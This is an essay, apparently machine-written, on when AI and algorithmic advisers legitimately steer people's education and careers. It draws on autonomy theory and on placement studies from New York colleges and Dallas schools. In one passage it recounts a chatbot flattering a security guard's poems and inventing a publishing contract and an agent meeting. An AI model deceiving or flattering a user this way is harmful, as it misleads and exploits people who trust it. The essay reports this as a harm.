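# When AI tutors and advisers steer people's life paths: legitimate guidance and control

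## What steering a life path means and how to judge it

Long-term guidance is advice or placement whose effects build up over months or years and are hard to undo. Parents, teachers, doctors and careers officers have long given it, and AI systems and simpler algorithms now do too. Colleges place students in courses based on predicted success, employment services score jobseekers, hospitals rely on algorithms when planning patients' care, and people ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT whether to change careers.

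Steering someone means influencing which path she takes, by informing her, ranking her options, recommending one, setting a default or deciding for her. The term implies no blame, and covers both a doctor who explains two treatments to a patient and an official who assigns one. The usual standard for telling acceptable steering from control is autonomy, which means governing one's life by values and reasons one can endorse, with adequate options to choose from. This standard is fairly easy to apply to a purchase or a contract, but harder to apply to a career or an education, because these can change the values a person would use to judge them.

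### Ways of influencing a choice

Nell, an invented student, is eighteen and has offers to study either nursing or philosophy at the same university. She is drawn to both. Her adviser could be a person or a program, and for now it doesn't matter which.

The adviser might begin by informing Nell that nursing involves long hospital placements and leads to a registered profession, while philosophy leads to no particular profession. The adviser might then try to persuade her, by reminding her that she wants to help sick people soon and arguing that nursing serves that aim better. Nell can examine the argument, reply that her aim has changed, and walk away. Informing and persuading both work through her own judgement, and hardly anyone objects to either in itself, though whoever selects the facts already has some power over the result.

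Now suppose the adviser says nothing and moves nursing to the top of the list on Nell's screen. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of influence in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes the setting of a choice, which they call "choice architecture", in a way that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding any option or changing financial incentives much. The standard example is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.

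Next, the adviser plays on fear. It knows that Nell's father has just lost his job, waits for a bad evening, and tells her about a philosophy graduate who sleeps in a car. The story may even be true. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, so that she is no longer the author of her decision. They think the influence must be hidden because once Nell sees what the adviser is doing, she can weigh it like any other fact about her situation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues instead that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether the influence gives the other person good reasons. Klenk's view seems to fit Nell's case better, since fear can still affect her decision after she notices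 someone stoking it. Manipulation here therefore means influence, often hidden, that works by exploiting weaknesses in someone's decision-making instead of by giving reasons.

On that definition, the reordered list is a borderline case. If Nell can easily work out why nursing comes first, the order is little more than a nudge. If she mistakes it for a ranking of how well each course suits her, and the adviser put nursing first because she was likely to do so, the adviser has manipulated her.

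In coercion, by contrast, people understand their position but have no acceptable alternative, as when the adviser tells Nell that her bursary will lapse unless she picks nursing. What counts as acceptable varies from person to person, so a student with rich parents might ignore the same threat.

Finally, the adviser enrols Nell in nursing without asking her. If the adviser does this for her own good, it is paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing someone's judgement for that person's good. If the adviser does it because the local hospitals are short of nurses, it is instead using Nell for another purpose, which may be a worthy one.

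The form of an influence and the size of its effect vary independently, so these forms do not run from mild to severe. A default that Nell never notices could settle the next forty years of her life, whereas an openly coercive rule, such as a ban on practising without hospital training, may be easy to live with and easy to defend.

### Why life paths differ from everyday choices

In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compared ordinary decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. She thought decision theory fails for very small choices, such as taking one of several identical sweets, because there is no reason to prefer any of them. She thought it also fails for a few large personal decisions, which she called "opting".

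Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an earlier version of the essay from the mid-1980s, gives four marks of such a decision. It is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and values. It is irrevocable or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person is aware of both facts and believes that she has at least two viable alternatives. The option she rejects keeps a "shadow presence" in her life, and she judges how things turned out against it. One example in *Opting*, a person talented enough to choose early between the concert piano and mathematics, is close to Nell's situation.

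In two other cases, the person lacks part of this awareness. A person who is *converting* knows that her life is about to change but does not see herself as having a choice. She feels compelled, even if nobody is compelling her. Causes and motives move her more than reasons do, and afterwards she tends to look back on her old life as wrong. A person who is *drifting* knows that she is making decisions but does not know that they are big ones. She can see only in retrospect that a series of small steps fixed the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people becoming locked into a career or a marriage without ever definitely deciding on it.

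The difference between opting, converting and drifting depends on how the person sees what they are doing. Someone who watched Nell accept a place in nursing could not tell which of the three she did, even with a complete record of her clicks.

Ullmann-Margalit also describes a reasonable way to cope with an opting situation by reducing it to smaller, more ordinary decisions. A person unsure about accepting a professorship in a foreign country might teach there for a term first. Nell could spend a summer as a care assistant. Drifting also happens in small steps, but it differs from this approach because the person doesn't know where the steps may lead or can't retrace them. An adviser who gives Nell one module at a time might therefore be helping her avoid a blind commitment, or might be leading her into a profession without her having decided to enter it.

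This account has two limits. Ullmann-Margalit sets aside decisions that officials make about other people's lives, so her account doesn't directly cover a school that places a child. She also thinks opting is rare, and that a person may go through life without ever having to do it. If she is right, most people whom an algorithm guides are not opting, and drift is the more common danger.

The philosopher L. A. Paul made the problem more precise in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that a person cannot know what they are like until she has them, and some are personally transformative, meaning that they change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example of both is having a child. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2021) explains why such experiences pose a problem for standard decision theory.

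To apply the theory, Nell multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. For this she needs one scale of value. Suppose, leaving probabilities aside, that she now rates a life in nursing at 6 and a life in philosophy at 7. After some years on a ward she would come to value what nurses value, and would rate nursing at 9 and philosophy at 4. After some years of philosophy she would rate philosophy at 8 and nursing at 3. She should choose philosophy if she goes by her present values, but nursing if she goes by the values she would hold afterwards, because that path ends at 9 and the other at 8. (Whether one can compare the scales of two different future selves at all is a further puzzle.) An adviser who aims at her present preferences will therefore recommend philosophy, and one who aims at her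 later satisfaction will recommend nursing, even if both calculate correctly.

A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who put off having children because his friends all became boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit answers the question of whether he chose rightly by asking who is asking and on whose behalf. The same question applies to steering. Nell's later gratitude cannot by itself vindicate the adviser, because the adviser's push may have produced the standard by which she judges the outcome. If she were miserable later, that would still count somewhat against the adviser.

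Prediction can still be useful. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit wrote that people facing such decisions can hardly draw on the experience of others. In the 2006 version, she observes that marriage, though infrequent in any one life, is frequent in the world. This is the best argument for algorithmic guidance. The records of many thousands of students contain information about dropout, debt and employment that no eighteen-year-old could gather for herself. Nell would be foolish to ignore it, but it cannot settle which of the two scales she should use.

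Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes a third possibility between choosing by one's present values and being swept into new ones. An aspirant works towards a value she does not yet fully understand. Someone may take a music appreciation class because she suspects there is something in the music she cannot yet hear. She knows her reason is incomplete, but she makes the effort herself. If Callard is right, respecting autonomy must mean more than serving the preferences a person already has. A good teacher gives Nell reasons to persist with Kant before she can see the point of him, but leaves her to come to value him through her own work, and to stop if she finds nothing there.

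### Four standards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic. Autonomy can apply to a single act or to a whole life.

Joseph Raz gave one of the most influential accounts of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he calls the autonomous person part author of his own life. He is only part author because other people also shape his life. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, set out Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which coercion and manipulation both damage. Having many options does not make the range adequate. Raz imagines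 a man who has fallen into a pit and must live there, making choices all day about things like when to eat and sleep but having no say in the course of his life.

Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that having an adequate range of options is a much more demanding condition than people commonly suppose, and that there is no plausible case for providing everyone with such a range. If so, few people are autonomous by Raz's measure even before an adviser steers them, and it makes more sense to ask whether the steering left a person's range better or worse. Raz also claims that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good options, which *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds too strong. This matters because an adviser who is sure that philosophy is a waste of Nell's time could otherwise conclude that nothing of value is lost by overriding her.

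Children need a different standard because they do not yet have the abilities on Raz's list. In 1980, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed the child's right to an open future. Millum reconstructs his argument in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. Some rights, such as the right to practise a religion or choose an occupation, belong only to autonomous adults. A child cannot exercise them yet, but other people can violate them in advance. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust". In his example, someone who cuts off an infant's legs violates the right to walk down the pavement before the infant can take a step. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a paper on education, expands on his metaphor of a trustee, who protects the child's rights partly against the child herself.

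Millum distinguishes three readings of the child's right to an open future. On the strong reading, adults must, as far as feasible, keep open every option the child might permissibly choose as an adult. The moderate reading protects a reasonable set of options and skills, and the weak one protects only the child's growing capacity to choose. Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading because it provides no way to rank some options above others. But that reading is hard to believe, since an hour spent on piano can't be spent on chess or Mandarin, and a school closes some futures whatever it teaches. The moderate reading is sensible, but it doesn't follow from Feinberg's argument. Millum also finds a gap in the argument. Respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now, and a child's future right to make a choice doesn't imply that nobody may make it today. In a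 later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that whatever is sound in claims to such a right rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

The objections seem right about the proof. Still, a school that puts a twelve-year-old in a lower mathematics class owes her an explanation of which options that closes and for how long. Her interests are enough to justify that demand without a right to maximal openness.

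Raz and Feinberg are mostly concerned with what happens to a person, while Philip Pettit is concerned with what could happen. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) goes back to the Roman contrast between the free citizen and the slave, who was unfree however much latitude the master gave. Speaking to Persuasion, he describes a master so kindly and gullible that the slave can do nearly anything he likes, yet the Romans still counted the slave as unfree because he had a master. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes Pettit's definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the other's choices. Pettit has since replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", which makes clear that a master's good character does not end domination and that only an outside check can.

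Suppose the adviser *can* enrol Nell without asking, and nobody would review the decision, but the adviser is decent and never does it. Nell has her options, and no one has deceived or pressed her, so the other standards miss the problem. On Pettit's view, the adviser still dominates her. Critics think this view counts too much as domination. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* uses the example of a street robber, who has the capacity to interfere with passers-by. If capacity alone is enough, the concept is far too broad to describe domination as a social fact; if it is not, the theory slides back towards counting actual interference. The idea fits institutions better than muggers, because a college or a benefits office has a standing power over particular people, and one can find out who checks it.

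Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation supplies a fourth standard, which also has critics. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy must show it empirically. The distinction between single acts and whole lives helps here. One frightening story on one bad evening may leave Nell in control of her life, while a hundred over three years, each building on what the last revealed about her, might not. The critics are right that it would take evidence to show that she had lost that control.

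### Is some steering unavoidable?

Thaler and Sunstein have a reply to most of these worries. A university has to list its courses in some order, and a form has to have some rule for questions left blank. Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, quotes Sunstein's claim in a later book, *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), that choice architecture and nudges are inevitable, so it is pointless to wish them away. On Nell's list, for example, alphabetical order puts nursing above philosophy, and nursing gets whatever advantage the top place gives, although nobody intended it.

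Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that although choices are unavoidably framed in some way, nobody has to design the frame deliberately. In the same way, many old towns have streets that no planner laid out. Framing effects are also less common than popular books suggest, and some researchers find no evidence that nudges work once they correct for journals' preference for positive results.

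This is only partly convincing. Once the university learns that the first course on the list gains applicants, keeping the alphabetical order is also a decision, so the comparison with old towns is weaker. A better answer is that some order is unavoidable, as Sunstein says, but that this doesn't settle which order to use, who should choose it, or whether to tell Nell. An adviser who earns a commission for each nursing recruit can't justify a list by saying that alphabetical order would have produced the same one. Sunstein accepts much of this. He rules out nudges with illicit ends, and says that officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation. As Koralus points out, these concessions mean that each nudge needs its own defence beyond the fact that it is a nudge.

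Life paths add two difficulties. First, the usual case for defaults is that people face too many decisions to think about them all, which is more plausible for pension forms and privacy settings than for a choice of degree. Nell will choose a degree once, perhaps twice, and requiring her to answer the question is a very small burden compared with what is at stake. Second, Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase that is clear enough for a pension. In this case, the judge could be Nell the student, who rates philosophy at 7, or Nell the nurse, who rates it at 4.

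Koralus adds that when an AI system gives each student a differently ordered list, students have no shared experience from which to start a complaint, whereas people who all see the same warning label can compare notes and complain.

### Ji's illusion of opting

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on Ullmann-Margalit, Paul and Callard to argue that AI can preserve the look of choice while weakening the ability to choose. For example, a system may score and rank several careers, and a person may take the one at the top. She had options, but the scores made an open question about what sort of life to lead look like a forecast, and she never developed the means to ask that question for herself. She lacks what Ji calls "meta-capacity", the ability to form, test, revise and contest possible futures. The term extends the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai's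 idea of a capacity to aspire. Families, schools and role models help to sustain this ability.

Ji opens with two stories. In the first, a security guard in Guangdong wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts and showed them to a chatbot, which praised them. Over some months, it went on to promise him a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance and told him where in his town to meet an agent. When no agent came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the exchange and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. In the second, a student picks computer science when AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI then disrupts the junior jobs it was supposed to lead to.

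Ji concedes that teachers, families, markets and stories shape every aspiration, so influence alone cannot be the complaint against AI. The complaint is instead about "algorithmic compression", in which AI gathers scattered, revisable influences into one fast and closed pathway that seems self-chosen before the person has understood its costs and alternatives. This describes a possible harm well, but Ji gives very little support for the claim that it happens, or that it happens more with AI than with human advisers. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, and neither story illustrates compression. The guard was the victim of a fabrication, which is bad for familiar reasons. The student, as Ji tells it, took no advice from an AI system; the labour market changed around him. Human advisers can also compress people's choices. A careers officer with ten minutes per pupil, or a father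 who has settled on law, may close off more futures than a chatbot that will discuss any number of them at any hour.

To establish the claim, researchers would have to compare people who took AI advice with similar people who took human advice or none. They would look at how many alternatives people considered, whether they changed course, and whether they could later give reasons of their own. Asking people whether they felt free would not be enough, because on Ji's account the illusion can arise even when people have many options and don't feel forced.

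Ji also changes the meaning of "converting", a term borrowed from Ullmann-Margalit. Ji describes it as entering a path through coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's convert merely feels that there is no other way. Ullmann-Margalit's version suits the AI case better. She speculated that people find opting so hard to face that they arrange for one alternative to "loom as compelling and inevitable". A "94 per cent match" beside the word *nursing* would make that much easier. If she was right, the illusion that there is no other way comes partly from the chooser's wish for relief from the decision, and a less insistent system would not remove that part.

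The remaining argument is narrower, but it goes beyond the truism. A menu and an "accept" button are poor evidence that someone has chosen a path, so a designer cannot answer every complaint by pointing to them. Ji also argues persuasively that people without informed parents and good teachers run the greater risk. A recommendation may be the only guidance they have, rather than one input among many, so they are the most vulnerable if it is wrong. This would be true even if AI compressed nothing, and it is a reason to consider who receives the advice as well as what the advice is.

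### Six working questions

The standards above disagree in places, and no single one covers a child in a mathematics class, a jobseeker who has been given a score, and an adult talking to a chatbot. The questions below draw on the most useful part of each standard, but the full list does not come from any one source. They are meant to help readers examine the cases that follow, and counting the answers does not determine whether a system passes or fails.

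1. Can the person refuse at bearable cost? This comes from Raz's condition of adequate options, together with the idea of coercion as the removal of acceptable alternatives. The cost depends on who is refusing. Losing a bursary would settle the matter for Nell and might not for a richer student.

2. Does she know that someone is steering her, and towards what? The first half is from Susser and colleagues. The second is from Ullmann-Margalit, whose drifter sees every step and misses the destination.

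3. Whose goal does the steering serve? Sunstein's exclusion of illicit ends is one source. Koralus is the other, for asking whose agent an AI system is when it gives advice. The adviser who puts nursing first may be working for Nell, for the hospitals or for a commission.

4. Does the influence work through reasons? The contrast between persuasion and manipulation in Susser and colleagues is the basis, and Klenk's objection explains why this is a separate question from the second. Callard adds a qualification: the reasons may be ones that Nell can so far only half appreciate.

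5. Can she reverse the path? Ullmann-Margalit made irrevocability a mark of big decisions, and Feinberg explains why it matters more when the person is a child. Formal permission to switch is only part of the answer, since lost years, money and lapsed eligibility can make the permission worthless.

6. Can she challenge the advice? Pettit is the main source, because on his view the kindness of the powerful does not make anyone free, and Ji counts the ability to contest a proposed future as part of being able to choose one. Nell needs more than a sympathetic adviser. Someone other than the adviser must be able to look at the decision again and change it.

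## Placing students by predicted success: New York colleges and Dallas schools

The bluntest way to steer Nell was to enrol her in nursing without asking. American community colleges do something similar to new students every term. These colleges offer two-year degrees and admit almost anyone who has finished high school. New students sit a placement test in maths and English, and the college then puts them in either college-level courses or remedial ones, which go back over school material. Students pay tuition for remedial courses but earn no credit towards their degrees. In the 2011–12 academic year, 68 per cent of students at two-year colleges had taken at least one remedial course.

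Sorting students into courses of different levels is called tracking. The tests colleges use for this hold back some students who could have passed the harder course and let in others who fail it. Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (2021), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, tested a formula that used more information. The experiment included 12,544 students who entered seven community colleges in the State University of New York system between 2016 and 2018. When a student took her placement exams, the software randomly assigned her to either the usual rule, which used only test scores, or the formula. Neither she nor her teachers knew which method had placed her. The researchers could work out where each method would have placed every student, and the most important results depend on that.

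### From a school record to a course

The formula was simple because nothing more elaborate would fit into the colleges' existing software. For each college and subject, the researchers used past students' records to fit a regression, the weighted sum of a student's characteristics that best predicted whether she would earn a C or better in her first college-level course. The inputs were mainly her high school grade average, her placement test scores, the years since she left school, and whether she had an ordinary diploma or the equivalent certificate for people who left early. Some colleges added class rank or state exam results, and one left out the placement test.

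Suppose, with invented numbers, that one college's formula for maths is:

chance of passing = −0.80 + 0.015 × school average + 0.004 × test score

Rosa has a school average of 80 and a test score of 55. Her predicted chance is −0.80 + 1.20 + 0.22, or 0.62. To place her, the college also needs a cut point, the predicted chance at which the placement changes. Rosa takes college-level maths if the cut point is 0.55 and the remedial course if it is 0.65, even though she and the accuracy of the forecast are the same in both cases.

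In New York, the faculty of each department chose the cut point. The researchers gave them a spreadsheet with a row for each possible value, showing the share of students who would enter the college-level course and the share of those who would probably pass. In one example, the existing test put 30 per cent of students in college-level maths, and half of them passed. A cut point of 45 per cent would have put 40 per cent of students there, and 60 per cent of them would have passed. The pass rate is higher than the cut point because every student placed in the course has at least a 45 per cent predicted chance of passing. Bergman and colleagues report that faculty chose cut points that would keep pass rates the same, which generally meant admitting more students.

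*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023), a follow-up of the same experiment, lists the colleges' cut-offs. They were 26, 40, 45, 60 and 73 per cent at the five colleges that used the formula for maths, and ranged from 45 to 67 per cent for English. A student with a maths forecast of 62 per cent would have been placed in college-level maths at four of the five colleges and in a remedial course at the fifth. The spread is large, even though each college had its own formula and the same student would not have had the same forecast everywhere.

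Choosing a cut point means weighing the harm of failing a college-level course, *f*, against the harm of taking a remedial course needlessly, *r*. Of a hundred students with Rosa's forecast, about 62 would pass the college-level course and 38 would fail. A cut point of 0.65 would place them all in the remedial course, which spares the 38 a failure but wastes a term for the 62. If a student's chance of passing is *p*, the expected harm of admitting her is (1 − *p*) × *f*, and the expected harm of holding her back is *p* × *r*. Someone who cared only about these two harms would set the cut point where they are equal, at *p* = *f* / (*f* + *r*). A cut point of 0.55 therefore suits someone who thinks failing is about 1.2 times as bad as a needless remedial term, and 0.65 suits someone who thinks it is nearly 1.9 times as bad. By the same arithmetic, the New York college that chose 73 per cent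 acted as if failing were 2.7 times as bad, while the one that chose 26 per cent acted as if the needless term were almost three times as bad as failing.

Probably nobody at either college believed this. They were looking at pass rates. A department can reasonably want a steady pass rate, but that is the department's aim, and it doesn't show how much a failed course or a lost term would harm Rosa.

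More accurate forecasts would shrink the problem without removing it. A perfect formula would give every student a chance of either 0 or 1, so any cut point in between would produce the same placements. The New York formulas were far from perfect. Test scores explained roughly 10 per cent of the variation in who passed maths and typically less than 1 per cent in English, and school grades added about 10 per cent in each. With a perfect formula, someone would still have to decide whether a C counts as success and whether students who are certain to get a lower grade should be allowed to try.

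### The students missing from the records

A college knows how a student did in college-level maths only if it let her take the course. The researchers could therefore fit their formulas only to past students who had gone straight into the college-level course, most of whom had done well on the placement test. These records include few students with good grades and poor test scores, the group the new method was supposed to help. For this group, the formulas have to extrapolate from students who mostly had better test scores. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

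The experiment allowed the researchers to measure the damage at one of the seven colleges. Of the students there who were eligible for placement, 99 per cent in English and 93 per cent in maths would have been admitted by at least one of the two methods. Because the method was assigned at random, the researchers could observe results for students of almost every kind. They then compared a model trained only on students whom the old test would have admitted with one trained without this restriction.

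In maths, the two models gave almost the same forecasts, with a correlation of 0.94, but in English the correlation was only 0.22. The researchers also tested each model on students who were not in its training data. They used the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for anything else). In maths the errors were 0.23 and 0.22. In English the error was 0.39 for the model trained only on admitted students and 0.23 for the other. Giving every student a 50 per cent chance would produce an error of 0.25, so the usual kind of English formula did worse at this college than a forecast made with no information about the students.

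This finding is awkward for a method that changed more than half of the placements in English. Yet the formulas the colleges used did better than the test. Students whom only the formula would have admitted passed more often than those whom only the test would have admitted, by ten percentage points in maths and twelve in English. Part of the reason must be that the English test was so easy to improve on. But a college that replaces its old rule without running an experiment will not find out how large its errors are, because its records lack the cases that would reveal them.

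### Who moved, and what followed

Among students whom the colleges placed by formula, 23 per cent got a different maths placement from the one the test would have given them, with 15 per cent moving up and 8 per cent moving down. In English, 55 per cent got a different placement, with 49 per cent moving up and 6 per cent moving down.

The formula had a smaller effect on the courses students took and passed than on where they were placed. The share placed in college-level English rose by 32 percentage points, but the share who enrolled in it in their first term rose by 13.6 points, and the share who passed it that term rose by about 7. In maths the increases were 6.6, 2.6 and 1.9 points. The later figures are smaller partly because students did not have to take either subject straight away. Students placed by the test attempted an average of 3.5 remedial credits. Those placed by the formula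 attempted 1.1 fewer and earned about half a college credit more. Students whom the formula placed in both subjects earned 1.3 more college credits.

Students in the formula group passed 63 per cent of the college-level credits they attempted, nearly the same as the 64 per cent in the test group. Faculty had chosen the cut points to produce this result, so it mainly confirms that the forecasts were good enough to hit a target. It still matters, because the usual fear about letting in more students is that more of them will fail.

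The formula narrowed some gaps between groups and widened one. Black students gained more places in college-level English than white students, and women gained more in maths than men. Students who received Pell grants, the federal aid for poorer students, avoided more remedial credits than others. Hispanic students also gained places in maths, but fewer than white students. These shifts arose because the old test underrated some groups. At the college with nearly complete results, Black students scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on the maths test than white students who were just as likely to pass the course, and women scored 0.30 lower than men with the same chance of passing. The formula reduced the first difference to between 0.05 and 0.07 and almost eliminated the second.

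The new system cost the colleges about $140 more per student than the test, largely because staff had to type in school transcripts by hand. Students saved about $150 each because they took fewer remedial courses, and Bergman and colleagues estimate that the total cost to everyone was $240 lower per student. Part of what students saved was tuition that the colleges would have collected for remedial courses. In the follow-up, Kopko and colleagues thought the system was unlikely to pay for itself for the colleges. Colleges therefore have some financial interest in whether they judge a student ready, although nothing suggests that this influenced the cut points in New York.

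### Nine terms later

Kopko and colleagues tracked the students for nine terms, or four and a half years, and published a journal version of the follow-up in June 2025. Across the whole sample, most of the early advantage faded. Students in the formula group were about 5 percentage points more likely to have enrolled in college-level English at some point and 2 points more likely to have completed it with at least a C. In maths, enrolment was still 2 points higher, but the gain in completion was indistinguishable from zero after the first term. Placement by formula had no overall effect on earning a qualification or transferring to a four-year college.

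They attribute the weaker results in maths to stricter cut points, but at four of the five colleges that used the formula for both subjects, the maths cut point was no higher than the English one. "Strict" must therefore refer to how many students meet the cut point. How strict a cut point of 45 per cent is depends on how many students' forecasts fall below it, so we can learn little from the cut point alone about how a college treats its students.

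The formula left most maths placements and about half of English placements unchanged, so the averages also obscure its effect on the students it moved. Kopko and colleagues therefore looked separately at students whom the two methods would place differently. Of those the formula would move up, some had been placed at random in the college-level course and others in the remedial one. The same was true of those it would move down, so the researchers could fairly compare similar students in different courses.

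| Students about whom the methods disagreed | Ever enrolled in the college-level course: placed by formula | Ever enrolled: placed by test | Difference in completing it with a C or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula moves them up, maths | 69% | 54% | about +8 points |
| Formula moves them up, English | 78% | 64% | about +7 points |
| Formula moves them down, maths | 62% | 78% | about −5 points |
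| Formula moves them down, English | 71% | 83% | about −7 points |

Students who moved up in either subject also earned about three more college credits over the nine terms. Those who moved up in English were 2.4 percentage points more likely to gain a qualification or transfer, though the researchers treat this finding with caution because they ran many such comparisons. Students who moved down in English earned about four fewer credits, while those who moved down in maths had no clear loss of credits overall.

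The students the formula moved down had weaker forecasts, but they did worse after being moved, even though the formula's predictions were better. This is hard to reconcile with the usual case for better prediction. If the formula helped by putting more students in the right course, the students it moved down should also have benefited, or at least not suffered. Kopko and colleagues conclude that access to college-level courses, more than accurate placement, may have helped the students who moved up.

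The puzzle arises because the formula only estimates a student's chance of passing if she goes straight into the college-level course. She needs to know whether she would do better that way or by taking the remedial course first. Suppose that Rosa's classmate Dev has a 40 per cent chance of completing college-level maths if he starts there, but a 33 per cent chance if he starts in the remedial course, because students like him often give up during it. Placing him in the remedial course because 40 per cent looks low would make him worse off, even though the forecast is correct. Bergman and colleagues mention that an algorithm could instead try to predict the effect of each placement on each student, but they say that colleges do not seem to set up placement in this way.

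These results do not show that colleges should abolish remedial courses. Every student in these comparisons had qualified for the college-level course under one of the two methods, so the results do not cover students who qualified under neither. The harm in New York also came from an older arrangement, in which students had to finish the remedial course before starting the college-level one. Many American colleges now let students take the college-level course immediately, with a support class alongside it. For colleges that keep placing students, Kopko and colleagues recommend using several measures and following whichever gives the student the highest placement, so the extra information can only move a student up.

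### Dallas makes advanced maths the default

New York students had limited ways to refuse. Before the exams, they could decline to take part in the research, and 856 of 14,273 did. Afterwards, they could postpone maths or English and take other subjects first, and about a fifth of the formula group did not follow their placement. But postponing maths is different from seeing the forecast and asking to try the harder course.

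The Dallas school district uses a softer kind of placement, which pupils and their families can decline. American schools teach maths in a fixed order, and a pupil who takes Algebra I in eighth grade, at about thirteen, is on course to reach calculus before she leaves school. Pupils used to have to opt in to this advanced route, which usually required a teacher to notice them or a parent to ask. Since 2019–20, any pupil who reaches the "Meets" or "Masters" band in the state's fifth-grade maths test has gone into honours maths in sixth grade unless she or her family declines. The rule is a test cut-off, cruder than New York's formula, and uses no forecast or model that learns from past pupils.

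Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller (2026), in *Closing the Gaps*, estimated the effect by comparing Dallas with a synthetic district. This was a combination of four other Texas districts (Houston, San Antonio, Alief and Aldine), weighted to resemble Dallas in its pupils and its algebra enrolment before the policy. Afterwards, the share of Dallas pupils who took Algebra I before high school rose 11.7 percentage points above the share in the synthetic district. They repeated this comparison for each of the other 46 large districts as if it had adopted the policy, and none had a bigger jump.

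Some of the 11.7 points may be due to better preparation rather than the policy. The share of Dallas fifth-graders who met the standard on the maths test rose from 32 per cent in the cohorts before the policy to 50 per cent in the cohorts it affected. In the other large districts, the share rose less, from 43 to 54 per cent. The pupils took these tests before the new default came in, so the policy can't explain the improvement, and better-prepared pupils might have taken more algebra anyway. This is unlikely to account for the whole effect, but it makes the exact figure less certain than the ranking among 47 districts suggests.

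Under the new default, the gap between Hispanic and white pupils fell by 7.6 points relative to the synthetic district, but the gap between Black and white pupils did not fall and may have grown slightly. Black pupils were less likely to qualify for the default. About 35 per cent met the test standard, compared with 54 per cent of Hispanic and 70 per cent of white pupils. Black pupils were also more likely to leave the district before high school, as 46 per cent did, and their new schools might not have had the same default.

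Most pupils coped with the harder course, though some who didn't might have coped with an easier one. In one cohort with a large rise in enrolment, about 90 per cent passed Algebra I, compared with nearly everyone in earlier cohorts. Texas has since passed a law to extend automatic enrolment in advanced maths to the whole state, to be rolled out in 2025–26.

Schools can enrol qualified pupils in advanced courses automatically, or they can tell families that a child is ready and leave the choice to them, which may seem more respectful. *Examining Effects of Advanced Course Automatic Enrollment Policies and Automatic Notification Tools*, from the American research institute AIR, brings together evidence on both approaches. In Washington State, automatic enrolment raised the number of pupils in advanced courses without lowering grades or graduation rates, but it had no significant effect on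 college enrolment. In a national randomised trial in 110 schools, pupils, families and counsellors were told that the pupil was ready for advanced work, and the pupil then chose. The notices had no overall effect on whether pupils took advanced courses the next year, though they did help pupils who were still learning English. They also made pupils 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to *plan* an advanced course for the year after that. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that much of a default's effect comes from the enrolment itself rather than from the news that a child has qualified.

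If a default works because people leave it alone, a low refusal rate is weak evidence that families agree with it. Better evidence would come from asking how many families knew they could decline, and whether those who stayed could say why. In defence of Dallas, the old arrangement was also a default. It left capable children in the ordinary class unless somebody spoke up, which disadvantaged those who had nobody to speak for them.

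Wake County in North Carolina had combined a forecast with a recommendation almost a decade earlier. Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2017) describe the policy in *Objective course placement and college readiness*. From 2010–11, the district used a commercial model to predict each pupil's chance of passing the state's algebra exam from earlier test scores. The district recommended accelerated maths for everyone with a chance of at least 70 per cent, a threshold that about 80 per cent of pupils met. Within two years, the share of middle-school pupils in accelerated maths rose from 40 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

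For pupils close to the threshold, the results were mixed. They generally passed the harder courses, but mostly with Cs and Ds, and about a third of those still on the accelerated route left it each year. One in seven of those who had started because of the policy was still on it by eleventh grade. Pupils from better-off families persisted far more often than poor pupils, and girls more often than boys. But the recommendation to take the accelerated route raised the share who intended to go to a four-year college by more than 20 percentage points. This is a large change in plans from a recommendation that pupils received at about age twelve and would not have received with a slightly lower test score.

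### Accuracy or a right to refuse

A college can end up with fewer students in the wrong course if it uses a less accurate placement method that students may refuse instead of a more accurate compulsory one. Suppose the compulsory method puts 250 out of 1,000 students in the wrong course and the less accurate method puts 300 there. If 80 of those 300 refuse their placement, and 20 students who were placed correctly refuse by mistake, the less accurate method leaves 240 in the wrong course, 10 fewer than the compulsory method.

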